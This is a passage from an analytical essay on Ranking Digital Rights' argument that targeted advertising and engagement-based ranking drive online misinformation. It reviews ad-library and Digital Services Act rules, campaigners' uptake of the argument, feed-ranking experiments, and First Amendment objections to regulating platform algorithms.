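The EU is stricter about political ads. A regulation that has applied in full since October 2025 lets organisations use personal data to target these ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data. RDR had proposed similar limits for all ads. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. Voters there no longer see political ads on those companies' services, whether targeted or not, but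 candidates can still post for free and benefit from how the services rank posts.

### A library of every ad

The next demand was for a public ad library, which would make targeted messages less secret. Journalists, rivals and regulators could use it to find ads that the platform never showed them and see who paid for each one.

Senators introduced the Honest Ads Act in 2017 to create such a library for political ads. The bill would require platforms to keep a copy of each ad and record its buyer, price, dates, number of views and a description of the audience it targeted. Facebook had a political ad library in 2020, but it left out the targeting information and relied on advertisers to label their ads as political.

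Maréchal and colleagues wanted Congress to pass the Act and then extend the library to all ads. They argued that no definition of "political" would cover every relevant message, and that an ad recommending bleach for Covid-19 could be dangerous without mentioning an election. A complete library would also help investigators find discriminatory job and housing ads. They wanted regulators and researchers to be able to audit the library, because it would otherwise be hard to catch a company that left ads out.

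In 2021 the House passed the Honest Ads Act's main provisions as part of a larger elections bill, which then stalled in the Senate. That year Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Social Media DATA Act, which would require large platforms to keep detailed ad libraries and open them to academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission. Neither proposal appears to have become law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* reports that when disclosure is left to platforms, they often omit data on how ads target people, and disclose only a narrow category of political ads.

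The EU adopted the wider version in Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable public library of all their ads. Each entry must show the ad, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached, and must stay up for a year after the ad last ran.

The Commission enforced this rule in December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three breaches concerned X's ad library, which was slow to use and lacked details such as an ad's subject and who had paid for it. The others concerned X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. On the same day the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its own library. The ad library rule is the clearest case of an RDR demand becoming enforceable law,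 though a library doesn't show which ordinary posts a platform has amplified.

### Shareholders and impact assessments

RDR's last group of demands was meant to change the companies' incentives. Facebook, Google and Twitter reported their advertising revenue, but not how much of it came from targeted ads. Maréchal and colleagues wanted them to disclose that share, so that investors could compare the income with the risks. Companies would also have to publish information about their social impact and carry out human rights impact assessments of their ads and algorithms.

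Investors would also need the power to act on what they learned. In 2019, 68% of Facebook's ordinary shareholders voted to replace Mark Zuckerberg as board chairman with someone independent. The proposal won only 20% of the total vote because Zuckerberg and his inner circle held shares carrying ten votes each. RDR therefore wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to phase out such shares and drop a plan that would make shareholder proposals harder to file.

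Relying on shareholders is the weakest part of the programme. They may worry about scandals, but they also profit from targeted ads. Twitter had no class of shares with extra votes, yet it left up more of the false posts in the Reuters Institute's sample than Facebook or YouTube did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission tightened the rules on shareholder proposals in September 2020, and Zuckerberg still controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes.

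Proposals for impact assessments have had more success in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services, including their recommendation and advertising systems, could harm fundamental rights, elections and public health. The platforms must act on the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. In RDR's pilot study, no company disclosed that it assessed the risks of its targeted advertising.

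### Who took up the argument

Most of the evidence for RDR's influence comes from its own 2023 retrospective, *Misinformation By Design*, which quotes its allies. Jesse Lehrich, co-founder of the campaign group Accountable Tech, told RDR that the first report was "formative" for much of the group's work, especially its campaign to ban surveillance advertising, which brought together more than 50 organisations. The campaign went further than RDR, which had not proposed a ban in 2020. The closest bill in Congress, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of January 2022, did not pass. It would have let advertisers target ads by little more than context and broad location.

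Sara Collins of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for free expression and an open internet, said the report helped explain how collecting data can lead to harmful content. But her organisation accepted only part of the argument. Its *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* restates the group's belief that direct regulation of algorithmic amplification "simply wouldn't work or would lead to bad results". This position is compatible with RDR's privacy proposals but rejects an option that RDR had left open.

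The best evidence that RDR influenced a bill comes from Anna Lenhart, a congressional aide who advised on Trahan's Social Media DATA Act. Lenhart told RDR that the report gave her useful examples of problematic ads, and she asked Maréchal for advice in several meetings while Trahan's office was drafting the bill. Maréchal also testified to Congress that year. RDR contributed to the drafting, but Lenhart was already working on ad targeting and ad libraries for Representative David Cicilline when the report came out, and she might well have proposed something similar without it.

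Ranking Digital Rights also noted that Cicilline mentioned the "business model" several times while questioning technology executives at an antitrust hearing, and that Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, mentioned it in a report on disinformation. This is very weak evidence that RDR's reports influenced either of them. Zuboff and Amnesty had used the same idea before RDR did, and "business model" is an ordinary phrase at an antitrust hearing. Khan's predecessor, David Kaye, had reviewed RDR's second report, so her office may well have known of it, but that wouldn't show it changed her conclusions.

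Lehrich's largest claim is that RDR's work helped make possible the Digital Services Act's limits on targeting minors and using sensitive data. The Commission's December 2020 proposal contained neither limit. The European Parliament added them after a long campaign by some of its members and European privacy groups. The EU's data protection supervisor had also called in February 2021 for an end to advertising based on pervasive tracking. RDR may have strengthened the case, but these European efforts influenced the law more directly.

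### How RDR used the argument afterwards

RDR applied the argument in its own company ratings. *Tackling targeted ads and algorithms* announced RDR's new standards for targeted advertising and algorithms, which RDR used to rate 26 companies in the index it planned for February 2021. The new indicators include whether a company discloses human rights impact assessments of its targeted advertising, according to *Online advertising, content moderation, and corporate accountability*.

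The guidance for these indicators is more carefully worded than the report that preceded them. In May 2020 Maréchal and colleagues had described the platforms' systems as "designed to prioritize" sensational content. Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* says that systems built to maximise engagement "can have the effect of" promoting inflammatory content. Under that wording, the effect need not be intended, and its cause is the pursuit of engagement, not ad targeting.

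RDR later asked for a stronger remedy. In November 2022 it responded to a Federal Trade Commission consultation on commercial surveillance, the tracking of people for profit. Ranking Digital Rights (2022) asked the Commission to treat commercial surveillance as an unfair trade practice, which would in effect ban surveillance advertising. It also asked for data minimisation, a list of permitted uses of data and regular audits. RDR now agreed with Accountable Tech's campaign, so the two may have influenced each other. The consultation had produced no rule by the time the Commission's leadership changed in January 2025.

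The comment also extended the argument beyond social media to Walmart, the grocery chain Kroger and the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens, all of which sell advertising based on what their customers buy. These companies collect a lot of personal data, but they don't run feeds in which a rumour can spread. The case for restricting them therefore has to rest on privacy and discrimination, the two harms RDR named in its headings on the subject.

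In a companion essay to its 2022 ratings, Ranking Digital Rights argued that governments would need rules for online advertising with or without a ban on targeting, including clear and well-enforced company policies on what ads may contain and where they may appear. Contextual ads can also carry harmful advice, such as recommending bleach.

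## Objections, and what later research shows

Facebook, Google and Twitter had a chance to respond to the first report in April 2020, and only Twitter didn't, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech companies' surveillance-based business models raise human rights concerns & threaten democracy* (2020).

Facebook (2020) wrote that it had made its ad system more transparent and removed thousands of targeting categories that could relate to protected characteristics, such as race. This partly answers RDR's complaint about discriminatory ads. Removing those categories does little about misinformation, because an interest in pseudoscience isn't a protected characteristic, and advertisers could still target people with that interest the same month. Facebook also mentioned its new human rights director and its Oversight Board, and said it was doing more human rights due diligence,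 which it hoped to discuss soon. RDR's criticism that the companies disclosed no such work on targeted advertising still applied, because Facebook had only promised to disclose something later.

Facebook pointed out that it had changed its News Feed in 2018 to favour "authentic engagement". *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that this update substantially altered the balance between political and other posts. A 2021 attempt to show less politics, however, cut the number of political posts by only about half a percent. The 2018 result supports RDR's view that ranking strongly influences what people see. It also means that a company can change its ranking a great deal while selling ads much as before.

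Google (2020) sent links to its AI principles, its ads policies and the settings that let users turn off personalised ads. Those settings give users some of the control that RDR wanted, but only over ads. Neither company disputed that its business model spreads harmful content, but their two public statements were too short for this to count as much of a concession. The more serious objections came from academics and lawyers.

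### Ranking, users and political elites

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, thinks critics of social media are blaming the wrong medium. In *Follow the Money, Back to Front* (2022), he argued that American democracy has a political problem that commercial media made worse long before Facebook existed. When most Americans had three television networks and one local newspaper, the profitable strategy was to offend nobody. Cable, satellite and deregulation then added channels, and it became more profitable to serve one large, alienated audience. Rush Limbaugh did this on talk radio in the 1980s, and Fox News did it on television from the 1990s. Hosts competed to confirm their audience's identity, and the audience rewarded politicians who appeared on their programmes.

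Benkler cites studies which found that a small minority of users, mostly conservatives over 65, share most of the false news on social media, and that they are looking for support for what they already believe. In a May 2021 survey, viewers of far-right television channels were more likely to hold the core beliefs of the QAnon conspiracy theory than people who didn't rely on television news. The survey is weak evidence about causes, since believers may choose those channels. Benkler's own history of QAnon involves both television and social media, since he traces it to a 2016 Fox News story that became the network's most shared on Facebook in that election cycle.

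Benkler doesn't mention RDR, but the two agree about more than his thesis suggests. Like RDR, he doubts that removing individual posts achieves much and wants to change what makes outrage profitable. He proposes a public database showing which ads ran beside which content, on television as well as online, so that people could see what each ad funded. RDR's ad library would instead show whom each ad targeted. Benkler admits that his database might have no effect, because some advertisers are happy to pay for outrage.

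If Benkler is right that elites and their audiences are the main cause, changing a platform's ranking should make little difference. Several experiments bear on this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets in a random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.)

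This is good evidence that ranking adds hostility beyond what people get by choosing whom to follow. Participants didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, so their clicks are a poor guide to what they say they want. That counts against the objection that the algorithm shows people angry tweets simply because they enjoy them.

Hostile posts also seem to affect how people feel about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. For the last seven days, it moved these posts down one group's feed and added more of them to another's, while control groups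 saw their normal feeds. Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder than theirs.

These effects are small, and the first could plausibly be close to zero, but they are fairly large for one week, about as much as American attitudes had shifted over three years. Another finding could weaken RDR's argument. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and moving them down didn't measurably reduce how much people used X. If that holds generally, a platform could demote such posts without losing much revenue, and its need for ad revenue doesn't explain why it hasn't. But political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would still promote the hostile ones along with the rest.

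During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They reported in 2023 that these users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. The users also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, which is the opposite of what one would expect from RDR's argument. This may be because Facebook's ranking algorithm also demotes posts that fact-checkers have rated false, and a chronological feed doesn't.

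Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason not to read too much into the lack of political effects. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched the other way didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that turns off a ranking system people have used for years may therefore miss most of its effect on them.

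Neither switch affected polarisation or which party people identified with. The effect of turning the algorithm on was measured in only about 1,200 people, all of whom had been using the chronological feed. Such users are a minority on X and may be unusual. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a platform's ranking can change political opinions.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested whether a network without a ranking algorithm could produce the same problems. It simulated 500 users, each a language model playing a person drawn from a US election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. They soon sorted themselves by party, about 10% of them held at least three quarters of all followers, and the more partisan users had slightly more followers than the rest. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation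 algorithms.

Their simulation doesn't quite show that, because half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. When Larooij and Törnberg put those posts in chronological order instead, followers were spread much more evenly, but the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. Language models may also exaggerate how partisan people are. I would therefore treat the simulation as a reason to doubt that chronological feeds are a cure, not as evidence that ranking is harmless.

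Most of this research measures hostility and political opinion, whereas RDR's main subject in May 2020 was false claims. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues address false claims more directly in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024). People in their study who stopped using Facebook before the election knew less about general news and possibly believed less misinformation. But quitting Facebook removes friends, groups, ads and ranking all at once, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

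On this evidence, Benkler is wrong if he means that platforms have no effect of their own. But the measured effects are modest and don't support RDR's description of the business model as "the real source of the problem".

### Whether advertising is to blame

Even if ranking does harm, advertising may not be the reason platforms rank as they do. Daphne Keller of Stanford, who was a lawyer at Google until 2015, raises this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). She addresses RDR more directly than the other critics, citing its reports in a footnote as an example of a "common critique" of ad-funded platforms. She agrees that ranking feeds by users' past behaviour is a problem, but suspects that the emphasis on advertising is "somewhat overstated".

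Her examples are services that spread falsehoods without much advertising. In the 1990s people forwarded dubious political emails to their relatives. Election disinformation went viral on WhatsApp when the app had neither ads nor ranking, and misinformation spread on Parler, a small social network, before it had built up an ad business. People also pay for gossip magazines. These examples show that false claims can spread without targeted ads, but not whether they would have spread further with them.

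Benkler's history poses a harder problem for RDR. Talk radio and cable news relied on contextual ads, and outrage still paid.

RDR's best reply is that ad revenue grows with every extra hour people spend on a service, while subscribers pay the same fee however long they use it. According to Keller, Facebook reported that demoting posts from pages people followed, including news pages, cut use by 50 million hours a day and took billions of dollars off its market value. But subscription services also need to keep people interested enough not to cancel. And advertisers sometimes put pressure on services over harmful content, as when they pulled money from YouTube in 2017 over extremist videos.

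Platforms have also reduced the reach of dubious material while still selling targeted ads. Facebook reported that demoting posts its fact-checkers had rated false cut their views by 80% on average. YouTube reported that changes to its recommendations cut the time Americans spent on "borderline" videos by 70%. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that platforms can change their ranking a lot without changing their business model.

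This is the least tested link in RDR's argument. None of the experiments described here switched users from targeted to contextual ads and measured how much false material they then saw.

Researchers have tested political ads more thoroughly. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The samples were 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads went to supporters of the advertiser's own party, and the most common kind asked for money.

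RDR had predicted that limits on political ad targeting would "dramatically reduce" election disinformation. The experiment didn't measure disinformation, but it makes it less likely that such limits would have changed much about the election. It doesn't rule out ordinary campaign effects, since the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute put the upper limit at 8.7 extra voters for each $1,000 spent, compared with an estimate of 6 for television ads. The average effect across tens of thousands of people could also be small even if a small group was seriously harmed, such as Black voters who received false information about when to vote. The experiment also left commercial ads in place, so it didn't test the effect of removing them.

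Unpaid posts may matter more than political ads. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 campaign in which people saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. This shifted their party preferences more than most well-studied campaign methods do. The result fits the finding that X's algorithm had a lasting influence because of the accounts it led people to follow. Together, the findings suggest that RDR was right to look beyond political ads, but that recommendations deserve more of the blame than ad targeting.

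The objections leave RDR's case about discrimination mostly untouched, and Keller sets discriminatory housing and job ads aside as a separate problem.

Targeted advertising also helps pay for free services, including for people who couldn't afford a subscription, and helps small firms with unusual products find customers. Suppose a shop that sells left-handed guitars bids $4 a click, one person in 500 might want one, and 5% of those people would click on the ad. The ad is worth 0.04 cents a view if it is shown to everyone, 20 cents if it is shown only to left-handed guitarists, and 2 cents on a guitar website where one reader in ten is left-handed. Contextual advertising, which matches ads to a site's content, therefore recovers only part of the benefit.

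The radiation-proof hat reached its buyers in the same way, so it is hard to stop one kind of targeting without the other. RDR's 2020 proposals would have kept some of the benefit, since the shop could still have reached people who had volunteered that they played left-handed. A full ban would remove the benefit entirely, and how much that matters depends on how much revenue would move to contextual ads instead of disappearing.

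### Reach, speech and the First Amendment

RDR hoped that rules about reach would avoid the constitutional problems of rules about speech. Keller argues that American courts don't see much difference. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable operators limit access to sexual programmes. The law didn't ban the programmes, but the Court held that burdening speech because of its content needs as strong a justification as banning it. An appeals court later held that election regulators couldn't restrict words in a web page's title more than in the text below, since the text is no use if nobody finds the page. A platform can choose not to recommend a conspiracy theory it hosts, but Congress generally can't order it not to.

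Keller also argues that RDR's objection to liability applies to rules on amplification. Companies that fear lawsuits over recommendations will demote too many posts, and the people who wrote them may never notice. Keller argues that if platforms can reliably identify illegal posts, the law might as well require them to delete those posts. If they can't, penalising amplification will suppress lawful speech just as penalising hosting does.

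This is a strong argument against bills such as the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act. It is weaker against RDR's main proposal, because a privacy law doesn't dictate which posts a platform must demote. Keller herself considers privacy and competition law the most promising routes. She also discusses a "circuit breaker" that would limit how fast any post can spread, regardless of its content, but points out that it would have slowed the spread of the video of George Floyd's death.

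Withrow and Weissmann (2025) are more sceptical of regulation. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, their paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doesn't discuss RDR but rejects much of the wider programme. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on Texas and Florida laws about content moderation. The Court wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. It then sent both cases back to the lower courts.

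Withrow and Weissmann conclude that regulating algorithms means regulating speech. That goes further than the ruling, which expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. RDR objected most to ranking purely by engagement, which is close to that case. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely declined to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works.

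They also object that personalisation is useful. A hiking app can't recommend nearby trails without the user's location, for example, and they criticise a 2021 Senate bill that would have required services to offer a version that doesn't use such data. RDR's proposal would allow the app to use the location, because the user shared it for that purpose.

Privacy rules can also be challenged in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, partly because it singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. A law that stopped companies from using data only for advertising might have the same weakness. Limits on what any company may collect, for any purpose, look safer, which is a reason to prefer RDR's data minimisation rule to a ban on targeted ads.

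Disclosure rules force companies to speak, even though they don't favour one opinion over another. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law on the transparency of online campaign ads. The Honest Ads Act could meet the same fate, though a law aimed at large platforms instead of news sites might fare better. Withrow and Weissmann see some value in giving independent researchers controlled access to platforms' data, if the law protects users' privacy and settles who is liable for a leak.

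Compulsory impact assessments face a similar risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In 2024 an appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. An American version of RDR's assessments would have a better chance in court if it covered how companies use personal data and whether their ads discriminate, but not which posts are harmful.
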